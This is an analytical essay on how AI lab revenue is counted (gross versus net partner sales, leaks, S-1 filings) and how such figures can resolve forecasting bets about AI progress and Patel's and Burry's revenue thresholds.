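Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. If a business pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and records Amazon's cut, about $16 on average, as an expense. If a business pays $100 to use one of OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this share was about $20.

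Both treatments comply with GAAP, the accounting rules that American companies follow. Under these rules, a company that sells its own product to the customer is the principal and books the full price, while a company that only helps another company make the sale is an agent and books its commission. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna said the distinction depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

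Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the company's draft prospectus. OpenAI considers Microsoft the main provider when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The two labs have different contracts with their partners, so both treatments could follow the accounting rules, but the resulting revenues still aren't comparable. OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

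Switching to net revenue would lower Anthropic's total only slightly. In 2025 it paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for distribution, just under 8 per cent of its revenue. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that about 44 per cent of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud providers still keep 16 per cent of that, net reporting would lower the total by about 7 per cent. A person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios a range of 6 to 10 per cent.

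Switching OpenAI to gross revenue makes a much larger difference, because it adds about $80 for each $100 a customer pays through a partner. This explains the two figures for September. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the $70 billion figure included partner sales in full because investors wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. The figure was $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis. OpenAI gave investors the two numbers at separate events, and the higher one reached the press without its explanation.

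In early September Axios reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue. By the end of the month the figure had risen by about 25 per cent on a consistent basis, although news reports suggested a rise of up to 75 per cent. On 9 October, news reports gave $70 billion as the run rate that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year. A judge searching for "OpenAI $70 billion" could easily confuse that forecast with the grossed-up figure for September, which was also $70 billion.

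A judge also can't safely convert net revenue to gross with a fixed percentage. In April one of Albergotti's sources said that gross reporting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. If OpenAI keeps 20 per cent, that implies partner sales of up to $10 billion a year, whereas September's $20 billion difference implies $25 billion. Either these sales grew about two and a half times in five months or the two calculations covered different things. According to the Reuters report in KSL, OpenAI leaves out sales through clouds such as Amazon's and Google's entirely instead of counting its share of them.

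Gross revenue measures demand better, because it includes everything customers pay for a lab's models and doesn't change if the lab renegotiates a partner's commission. A forecaster interested in how useful AI has become would usually prefer it. Net revenue is closer to what the lab can spend on chips and staff, and can be added to a cloud company's revenue without double counting.

Neither lab publishes both versions. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud company or how much it pays each of them, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain, and the public knows OpenAI's gross figure only from anonymous sources. It is usually better to use the revenue each company reports and set the threshold well outside the range where the accounting could change the result.

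### Audited accounts, company statements and leaks

Leaked revenue figures for Anthropic's completed quarters were close to those the company later reported, although Albergotti had warned in April that leaked figures "hardly ever match up" with those that companies publish when they go public. In August Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported documents in which Anthropic told investors that its second-quarter revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year. The growth in the company's later filing was 14.7-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quoted a leaked figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, less than 1 per cent below the $16.956 billion that the company reported a few days later. The adjusted profit margin was 11 per cent in that leak and 15 per cent in the company's report.

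Leaked forecasts and run rates were less accurate. Anthropic had reportedly projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, and the result was 6 per cent higher. OpenAI's leaked September run rate was 40 per cent above the company's own measure, although the sources had correctly reported what OpenAI told investors. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a leak about a finished quarter is much safer to use than a leaked run rate.

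Two news reports may also come from one source. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported that figure, and Bloomberg then confirmed it with an anonymous source. OpenAI declined to comment. The company had shared its results with investors on a call on 10 November, so both outlets may have relied on people who heard the same presentation. A rule requiring "two independent reports" would offer little protection here.

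An official company statement has a named author who can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, and it comes out sooner than an audit. But a company can choose which measure to publish and when, so a statement is useful only if it gives the kind of revenue the indicator specifies.

A public listing removes most of this choice. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The filings include audited accounts for 2025 and unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026. In them, Anthropic defines revenue as income from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and counts cloud-marketplace sales at their gross value (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First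 Read*).

An S-1 is still a draft. The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy or adequacy. The SEC can ask for more information during its review, and its letters to Anthropic will later become public. Axios expects these to include the company's reasons for booking partner sales gross. If the SEC made Anthropic change this accounting method, its reported revenue for past quarters could fall by several per cent even though customers had paid the same amount.

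A listed company must publish quarterly results and an audited annual report, normally within about three months of the year's end. That gives an indicator a predictable resolution date and a figure that neither side can dispute for long. An indicator that combines the two labs' revenue gets this benefit only when both are listed. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If it delays again, perhaps nobody outside the company will see its audited accounts for 2026. Any indicator that includes OpenAI therefore needs a fallback source and a date after which the judge will use it.

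### Resolving Patel's $40 billion to $200 billion band

Patel's band runs from $40 billion to $200 billion of cumulative revenue for 2026. "Cumulative" rules out a run rate, but Patel did not specify which labs to include, the accounting basis or the source.

Most of the revenue is already known. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI's was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Reuters, and $10 billion in the third. Augment, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. This second-hand figure is plausible because OpenAI started the year at an annual run rate of $20 billion, or $5 billion a quarter, and reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter.

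A reasonable estimate of Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue is $21 billion. Its run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and, by Sacra's estimate, $80 billion at the end of October. A straight line between the two gives $67.5 billion in mid-August, close to the third quarter's actual annualized revenue of $67.8 billion. Extending the line to mid-November gives about $20.6 billion for the fourth quarter, and a faster rise to $100 billion by the end of December would give about $21.5 billion.

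OpenAI would bring in $12.5 billion over the quarter if its run rate stayed at September's $50 billion, and about $15 billion if the rate rose steadily to $70 billion by the end of December. The $12.5 billion figure seems safer, since OpenAI was raising money when it expected to reach $70 billion.

| Revenue in 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 (estimate) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported (gross) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 54.2 |
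| OpenAI, as reported (net) | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| Both | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 89.1 |

*Rounded figures may not add up exactly.*

The result does not require a precise fourth-quarter estimate. By the end of September, the two labs had booked about $56 billion, above the $40 billion lower limit. To pass $200 billion, they would need another $144 billion in the fourth quarter, more than five times what they earned in the third.

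Taking 7 per cent off Anthropic's revenue puts both companies on a net basis and gives Anthropic about $50 billion for the year. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40 per cent, the difference between its two September figures, puts both on a gross basis and gives OpenAI about $49 billion. The 40 per cent may be too high for the early months, but adding half of April's $8 billion for the first half of the year and half of September's $20 billion for the second gives the same $14 billion increase.

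Estimating revenue for Google, xAI and the other labs requires a cruder method. In June the generative AI market excluding OpenAI and Anthropic had a run rate of roughly $85 billion. Treating that figure as the market's revenue for the year gives a generous upper limit on the other labs' revenue, because it includes companies that sell AI products without training frontier models.

| Accounting basis | OpenAI and Anthropic, $ billion | With the rest of the generative AI market, $ billion |
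|---|---|---|
| Both net | 85 | 170 |
| Each as it reports | 89 | 174 |
| Both gross | 103 | 188 |

Every total falls inside Patel's band, so the indicator resolves clearly despite its loose wording. The figures in the right-hand column are less certain. The highest could pass $200 billion if the rest of the market grew very quickly in the second half of the year, but only under a definition that counts every seller of generative AI as a lab. By Patel's test, AI progress had neither slowed nor accelerated significantly relative to expectations, although Patel moved to shorter timelines that November for other reasons.

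A single threshold of $100 billion, a round number that a forecaster in January could easily have chosen, would have been much harder to resolve. The two labs' combined revenue would probably fall short of it on the figures they report, but just pass it if both counted partner sales in full. Any threshold between about $85 billion and $103 billion has the same problem. The way partner sales are counted changes the total by about a fifth, so a threshold needs to be at least that far from the likely result unless the two sides have agreed on how to count them.

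The upper limit of the band could also have been a problem if Patel had chosen the run rate at the end of December instead of the year's revenue. The two labs' year-end forecasts add up to $170 billion. If OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion is on its usual net basis, adding 40 per cent to convert it to gross revenue brings the total to $198 billion. The bet would then depend on a margin of 1 per cent, calculated from two forecasts and an approximate conversion.

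### A model definition

For a bet on 2027, the two sides could agree on the following wording, with $250 billion as an illustrative threshold:

> The threshold is met if OpenAI and Anthropic together recognise more than $250 billion of revenue for calendar year 2027. The judge will use the first audited annual accounts each company publishes for that year and will accept each company's treatment of partner sales in them. If a company has not published those accounts by 30 June 2028, the judge will use the median of the full-year recognised revenue figures that Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times have reported for it, ignoring run rates and forecasts. The bet is void if either company changes its treatment of partner sales after the two sides sign and the total is within 20 per cent of the threshold.

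## What lab revenue says about AI progress

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years could take this growth as confirmation, while a person who expects slow change could reply that businesses were only catching up with existing models. Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't tell from the total how much of the growth came from each.

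### Why revenue is worth watching

Labs can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but revenue depends on customers finding the model useful enough for their own work to pay for it. A company can make its sales look better than they are for a few months, but customers who get nothing from the product stop paying, and auditors eventually check the accounts.

Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later than the *AI 2027* side does, also favours revenue. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil argues that no benchmark measures whether AI can automate remote work, and that revenue trends are probably the most reliable to extrapolate. Erdil would use the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as to AI labs. But to turn any revenue trend into a date, a forecaster must first decide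 how much revenue would correspond to automating all remote work.

Revenue also funds further progress. A lab with higher sales can buy more computing power, train a better model and sell more of it. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade. Some of that money would presumably come from revenue or debt raised against revenue. A year of weak sales would therefore be a reason to expect slower progress later, even if models improved on schedule that year.

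### What else affects revenue

Revenue can keep rising for years without better models, because most potential customers have yet to adopt the existing ones. Epoch AI roughly estimated how far it could rise. About 20 per cent of the world's $110 trillion economy consists of work that people could do remotely. If OpenAI's current and near-term products made that work 10 per cent more productive, and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, it would earn about $220 billion a year. That is roughly two and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic will together book for 2026. The productivity gain and OpenAI's share of it are guesses, but if they are about right, revenue could more than double again with little change in what models can do.

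Prices depend on competition as well as usefulness. In the discussion by Burry and colleagues, Patel argued that the labs can earn high margins only while progress stays fast, since a customer will never pay more for a model than a replacement would cost. If progress stalled and cheap rivals caught up, revenue could fall even if users got as much from AI as before.

A lab can also run short of computing power. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes how heavy demand for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the service worse and led to tighter usage limits. Developers then moved back to OpenAI, which had more computing power on the way. When a lab can't meet demand, its revenue understates that demand, and a new data centre can raise sales even if the model hasn't improved.

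Customers may also misjudge what they are buying. Patel mentioned a METR study in which developers working on code they knew well merged about 20 per cent fewer changes when they used AI tools. Clark replied that it would be odd if more and more developers were enthusiastically making themselves less productive. Clark's view has held up better. Another METR study, cited by the AI Futures Project, found that AI made developers 4 to 20 per cent faster, and METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

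Revenue lags capability because customers need time to try a model and build it into their work. This supports Patel's view that application revenue had so far been less informative than predictions about capability.

### Better models or more customers

You and Bye divide the causes of revenue growth into progress (better models) and diffusion (wider use of existing models). Diffusion slows after a few years, once most of the likely customers have signed up. Progress can keep revenue growing for longer if each new level of capability attracts new customers.

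The arrival of ChatGPT is the clearest example of such a wave. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2023, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, started another wave in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The two labs' combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing 7.5-fold a year. Growth should soon slow if coding agents are the last big wave, but it may not if agents that can run large projects or do other office work come next.

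You and Bye also calculated how long rapid growth could last. Revenue that triples every year grows roughly tenfold every two years. The labs' $105 billion in revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy, so at that rate it would match the economy's present size in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that growth must either slow within six years or change the whole economy. They don't consider six more years of tripling a reasonable forecast.

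Other companies' histories suggest that AI labs' revenue growth will slow. Epoch AI found seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of revenue in under ten years, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Only Nvidia, Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion. OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and will probably book about $35 billion in 2026, a 2.7-fold increase and a larger one than any of those three achieved.

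The table compares steady tripling with the kind of slowdown You and Bye describe for a maturing industry. In the slowdown, revenue triples, then doubles, then grows by 50 per cent and finally by 25 per cent.

| Combined run rate in August | If it triples every year | If growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $315 billion | $315 billion |
| 2028 | $945 billion | $630 billion |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | $945 billion |
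| 2030 | $8.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

Two people who expected these two futures would have nothing to bet on for 2027. Their forecasts for 2028 would differ by a factor of 1.5, but a change in how partner sales are counted could partly hide that difference. By 2029 the forecasts would differ by a factor of three, and a threshold of about $1.6 trillion would separate them well. But the two people would have to wait three years for that test, and one of them would expect AI to have taken over a noticeable part of the economy by then.

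Revenue growth already shows some signs of slowing. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, then took around four months to double again. The two labs' recognised revenue rose by about 76 per cent between the first and second quarters and 48 per cent between the second and third. But growth of 48 per cent a quarter still compounds to almost fivefold a year, faster than in either 2024 or 2025.

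### From revenue to automated coding

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one way to estimate when AI will take over programming at the labs. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The estimate takes three steps:

1. The forecasters compare the leading lab's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index.
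2. They guess how much revenue the leading lab will have when it reaches the milestone, and work out which index score corresponds to that revenue.
3. They use the rest of their model, which projects computing power and improvements in algorithms, to estimate when AI will reach that score.

If R₀ is the leading lab's revenue today and E₀ is today's index score, revenue at a future score E is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15).

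In mid-2026 the project put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose the leading lab has a run rate of $65 billion and the milestone corresponds to $650 billion, a figure invented for this example. The formula puts the milestone at a score of 176, one year away. The project's forecasters doubt that tenfold growth will last, and assume that revenue is now growing 5- to 7-fold a year. At those rates, reaching the milestone would take 14 to 17 months.

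A tenfold change in the revenue guessed in the second step moves the date by only a little over a year. If the milestone corresponded to $6.5 trillion instead of $650 billion, the wait would be 28 to 34 months. A slowdown in revenue growth matters at least as much. If revenue tripled each year, reaching even $650 billion would take 25 months.

Because the model ties revenue to capability rather than to dates, it can allow for slower data-centre construction. It can also allow for feedback, in which AI that automates coding and research speeds up AI progress and therefore revenue growth. After the Automated Coder, the model estimates when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It leaves out the share of computing power that a lab uses to serve customers and the profit margin on that service, which also affect revenue. The forecasters say they used judgement to adjust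 for both.

The forecasters give revenue less weight than their preferred measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that uplift is 2 today and thinks the Automated Coder milestone requires about 20. He expects the gain (uplift minus one) to double every five months, which would take it from 1 to 19 in about 21 months. People disagree less about how much uplift an Automated Coder implies than about how much revenue, but current uplift is harder to measure than revenue.

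Estimates based on revenue, uplift and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates for the milestone. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. It is probably a weak reason, because all three estimates use the same projections of computing power and algorithms, and the same people chose the numbers for each. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

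### Forecasts for 2025

The best record of what people expected is a survey by the website AI Digest, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, they were unusually bullish about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. The survey asked them to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, as well as benchmarks, risk levels and public concern about AI.

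The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. Only 58 per cent of the 111 revenue ranges contained it, the lowest share for any of the seven questions with ranges.

Part of the error came from the survey's starting revenue figures. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), AI Digest's own account, lists them as $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. But the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's run rate was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, a total of about $6.4 billion without xAI.

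The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure respondents saw. Applying the same growth to the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the $14.4 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

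Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would have lowered their forecasts. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue, while 22 were too vague to classify. Anyone who just multiplied the starting figure would have got the same answer under either reading.

The respondents seem to have discounted the companies' own expectations. In September 2024 OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. To earn that much from a starting run rate of $5.5 billion, it would have needed a run rate of $18 billion to $21 billion by December, more than the median respondent expected from all three labs. By the middle of 2025 Anthropic's run rate had passed $4 billion, up from about $1 billion in January. Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *It's Time to Take Anthropic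 and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that such projections might have sounded crazy six months earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion and later wrote of having "completely bombed" the revenue question. Cotra first blamed misreading the question as asking for the full year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. But Cotra then concluded that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the misreading probably made no difference. Cotra had also been somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks, so judging Cotra's general optimism about AI by the benchmarks would have led to the opposite conclusion from judging it by revenue.

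Other forecasters made much the same mistake. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) used the survey's revenue question and at one point had a median forecast of $15.7 billion from seven people. In February 2025, nine forecasters answered the same question on Metaculus for a Harvard student group, and their median was $18.2 billion. Both groups were tiny, but the result was above the 75th percentile of each group's forecast.

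### Did revenue separate the two sides?

There is little evidence that lab revenue in 2025 helped settle the disagreement over how soon human-level AI will arrive. Survey respondents who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on the benchmark questions, but neither Epoch AI nor the AI Futures Project published the same comparison for revenue. The respondents as a group expected rapid progress and still underestimated revenue by almost half, so a typical sceptic would probably have done no better.

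Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that AI will suddenly take off, noted in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* that OpenAI was aiming for $30 billion of revenue in 2026 and Anthropic for $15 billion. He predicted that both would meet and perhaps exceed their targets. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had the leading lab earning $45 billion in 2026. The Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) will judge that figure by revenue from January to December, not by a run rate.

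Cotra predicted a combined December run rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 60 per cent chance of a total between $60 billion and $300 billion. Cotra described $110 billion as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times Cotra's figure of $30.5 billion for December 2025. A fivefold increase would have brought the total to about $150 billion.

| Forecaster | View of AI progress | Measure for 2026 | Forecast | Latest estimate |
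|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | No sudden take-off | OpenAI's revenue | $30 billion, perhaps more | $35 billion |
| Lee | No sudden take-off | Anthropic's revenue | $15 billion, perhaps more | $54 billion |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research within a few years | Leading lab's revenue | $45 billion | $54 billion (Anthropic) |
| Cotra | 10 per cent chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 | December run rate of three labs | $110 billion | $130 billion in the autumn, without xAI |

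*AI 2027* came closer than Lee on the leading lab with a forecast more than half a year older, but its figure and the labs' targets were still too low. Extrapolating past growth, a much simpler method, did well. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each lab's past run rates and got 3.4-fold annual growth for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic, but warned that growth this fast often slows. From run rates of $20 billion and $9 billion at the end of 2025, those growth rates imply $50 billion for OpenAI by the end of September and $61 billion for Anthropic by the end of October. The actual figures for those months were about $50 billion and $80 billion.

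AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again included a question about revenue, along with one about uplift, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions could show whether those who expect high revenue also expect AI to speed up the labs' own work.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the highlights of its late 2025 survey, the measure closest to lab revenue was top AI companies' market value per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panellists attributed high valuations and rapid data-centre construction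 to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue sharply without more staff. Market value is a poor substitute for revenue because it also reflects investors' hopes.

The 2026 figures favour people who expected high revenue, but they are much weaker evidence against Lee's view of AI. Lee wrote that businesses had plenty of room to automate parts of their work "even without new model capabilities", so a good year for sales fits that view. Lee also gave a 90 per cent chance that American economic growth would stay below 3.5 per cent, according to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*. Anthropic could earn three times its target without making that forecast wrong. Somebody who expects a sudden take-off could have predicted modest revenue, because a lab close to automating its own research might keep its best model and most of its computing power for itself.

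## Application revenue and the $500 billion test

Burry's $500 billion threshold covers all end-user spending on AI. This includes spending on AI in other companies' coding tools, office software and customer-service systems, as well as on products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Burry's argument and Patel's reply

Burry argued that somebody has to buy AI, and that total spending in an economy grows by only 2 to 4 per cent a year. He estimated total software spending at less than $1 trillion. AI companies could take some of that spending, but probably at lower prices. In his example, a $50 AI product replaces a $500 software licence, so the customer gains and the software industry shrinks. At that discount, replacing all the world's software would bring in less than $100 billion. AI revenue could reach $500 billion only if customers also paid for things they had never bought from a software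 company.

Burry also compared $400 billion of Nvidia chip sales with less than $100 billion of end-user revenue. He was right about the revenue, which Exponential View's *Next 24 months in AI* (2025) put at around $60 billion for 2025. His chip figure looks high. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) puts Nvidia's data-centre sales at about $249 billion a year, based on the quarter that ended in January. The ratio is still about four to one, though this compares an annualised quarter of chip sales with a full year of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid around $30 billion for generative AI and Nvidia received $81.6 billion, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, which makes the ratio about 2.7 to one. Chip sales can exceed product revenue for a while without anyone losing money, because a chip serves customers for several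 years.

Patel objected that Burry was assuming a fixed amount of software to be written, a version of the "lump of labour" fallacy that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Patel argued that the market AI can address is labour, worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. The $500 billion threshold is more than half of Burry's software market, but at most 2.5 per cent of a labour market worth $20 trillion or more. Burry answered that new markets do emerge, but more slowly than people with a stake in them believe.

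The discount in Burry's example also applies to labour. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, it has to replace work that now costs $5 trillion in wages to earn $500 billion. Burry's software market is too small for that, but Patel's labour market could be large enough, so the threshold tests a point they disagree on.

Current spending per worker shows how far away $500 billion is. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, says in an interview with Excess Returns (*Full Transcript*) that the median American company on the payments platform Ramp was spending $11 per employee per month on AI. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take 3.8 billion employees, nearly half the people on Earth. Uber has said it will spend up to $1,500 a month per engineer, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. At that level, 28 million workers would be enough.

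### Counting each dollar once

Anyone calculating application revenue from company accounts will find the same money in several of them. For example, a user might pay $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker might pay a lab $60 of that for access to its model, and the lab might pay a cloud company $30 of that for computing.

| Company | Receives | Pays its supplier | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | $100 | $60 | $40 |
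| Lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | – | $30 |
| Total | $190 | | $100 |

Adding up the three companies' revenues gives $190, although the user spent only $100. To get the right total, an analyst can either count only the user's payment or add up what each company keeps.

These methods produce very different revenue figures for the "application layer", the term Burry used. In the example, application revenue is $100 if it means what users pay and $40 if it means what the coding tool keeps. The difference was much larger in the first quarter of 2026. DeLong reports that customers paid $30 billion, of which application companies kept $2.5 billion, model makers $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. Application revenue was $120 billion or $10 billion at an annual rate, depending on the method. Burry had earlier spoken of "end-user AI product revenue", which fits the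 larger figure.

Outsiders can rarely trace these payments. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* uses leaked figures for one real chain, which links the coding tool Cursor to Anthropic and Amazon. But the figures include storage, databases and everything else Cursor and Anthropic bought from Amazon, and leave out what they paid other cloud providers.

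AI companies are also each other's customers. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* estimates that Meta accounts for 3 to 5 per cent of Anthropic's business. If Meta's programmers use Claude to maintain Instagram, Meta is an end user. If they use it to build an AI product that Meta then sells, the payment to Anthropic is a cost of that product, and adding both companies' sales counts it twice. SpaceX, which owns xAI, competes with Anthropic and Google but also rents computing capacity to them, under contracts that Azhar puts at more than a billion dollars a month.

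### AI inside other products

Companies that add AI to an existing product often don't disclose how much revenue the AI brings in. Dubach points out that American accounting rules don't require them to report AI as a separate segment. If an office-software company adds an AI assistant and raises its monthly price from $20 to $25, its AI revenue could be the $5 increase, the whole $25, or nothing if customers would have accepted the increase without the assistant.

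Published totals differ widely for this reason. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) puts spending on generative AI at $37 billion in 2025, but it covers only American businesses and leaves out AI features in existing software. The research firm Gartner includes the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. Its forecast for the same year was $1.478 trillion, about 40 times as much.

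Advertising revenue is even harder to attribute to AI, because advertisers pay to reach people and may not care whether AI chose the audience. Meta's AI-assisted advertising had a run rate above $60 billion, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Meta would have sold many of those advertisements without AI, so only the extra sales are a fair measure of AI's contribution. Estimating them requires knowing what the same advertisers would have spent without AI.

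### How close 2026 came

Exponential View estimates that generative AI revenue outside China was $110 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, and $175 billion a year at June's pace. This is the best available total. Exponential View modelled about a thousand companies that say they sell generative AI, using filings and confirmed press reports where possible, and gave every figure a confidence rating. It then modelled the finances of the main labs and cloud businesses to work out how much of each payment went on to a supplier, and removed the revenue counted twice. It checked the result against chip purchases and data-centre capacity.

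Neither figure is audited, and the large cloud companies don't report their AI sales consistently. The total also includes the computing that labs rent to train models, which their investors partly pay for and no end user has bought. Application revenue in Burry's sense was therefore below $175 billion, and probably above $90 billion, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at the time. Dubach, who accepts only regulatory filings and dollar figures that executives have disclosed, finds $63 billion to $73 billion of business AI revenue as of May. A lender could rely on that estimate more safely, but it leaves out most of what private labs earn.

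The table starts with Exponential View's $175 billion and shows how that figure changes under other definitions. The figure for all advertising is Patel's $400 billion a year for the big technology companies. The cloud figure combines Dubach's $37 billion for Microsoft and $15 billion for Amazon.

| What counts as application revenue | Annual amount | Above $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| AI products that application companies disclose (Dubach) | $21 billion | No |
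| All generative AI outside China, without double counting | $175 billion | No |
| The same, plus Microsoft's and Amazon's AI cloud sales | $227 billion | No |
| The same $175 billion, plus Meta's AI-assisted advertising | $235 billion | No |
| The same $175 billion, plus sales by Nvidia and other chip designers | $561 billion | Yes |
| The same $175 billion, plus all big technology companies' advertising | $575 billion | Yes |
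| Everything Gartner includes, forecast for 2026 | $2.59 trillion | Yes |

Adding cloud sales counts most of them twice and still leaves the total far below $500 billion. Adding Meta's AI-assisted advertising as well brings it to only $287 billion. The test would be passed if every advertisement that AI helps to place counted, but that would include nearly all advertising on Google and Facebook. Gartner's forecast of AI spending, reported by Digital Applied (2026), is five times the threshold, so a careless judge could see it in a headline and declare the test passed.

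On any reasonable reading, application revenue did not reach $500 billion in 2026. Exponential View's annualised total was $175 billion in June and would have had to almost triple by December. In August, You and Bye described it as approaching $200 billion. But Burry named no deadline, and allowing a few more years could change the result. The next table projects the total from June at three constant growth rates.

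| Growth per year | Revenue in 2027 | Revenue in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $270 billion | $400 billion |
| Twofold | $370 billion | $730 billion |
| Threefold | $580 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Revenue would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year to pass $500 billion in 2027. It grew 3.3-fold in 2025, and Azhar says that growth in the summer of 2026 was about as fast as in the previous December. A test with a 2026 deadline was nearly certain to fail, and one with no deadline would probably succeed eventually even if AI spread slowly. A bet on 2027 would be informative because its outcome is less predictable than either of those.

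### Why low revenue need not mean weak AI

Burry's favourite story shows how a useful technology can leave its buyers no richer. When Warren Buffett owned a department store in the late 1960s, the store across the street installed an escalator, so his had to install one too. Neither store gained an advantage, and only the shoppers benefited. Burry expects most uses of AI to turn out this way. Patel agreed that the value might go to customers and said this "sounds great".

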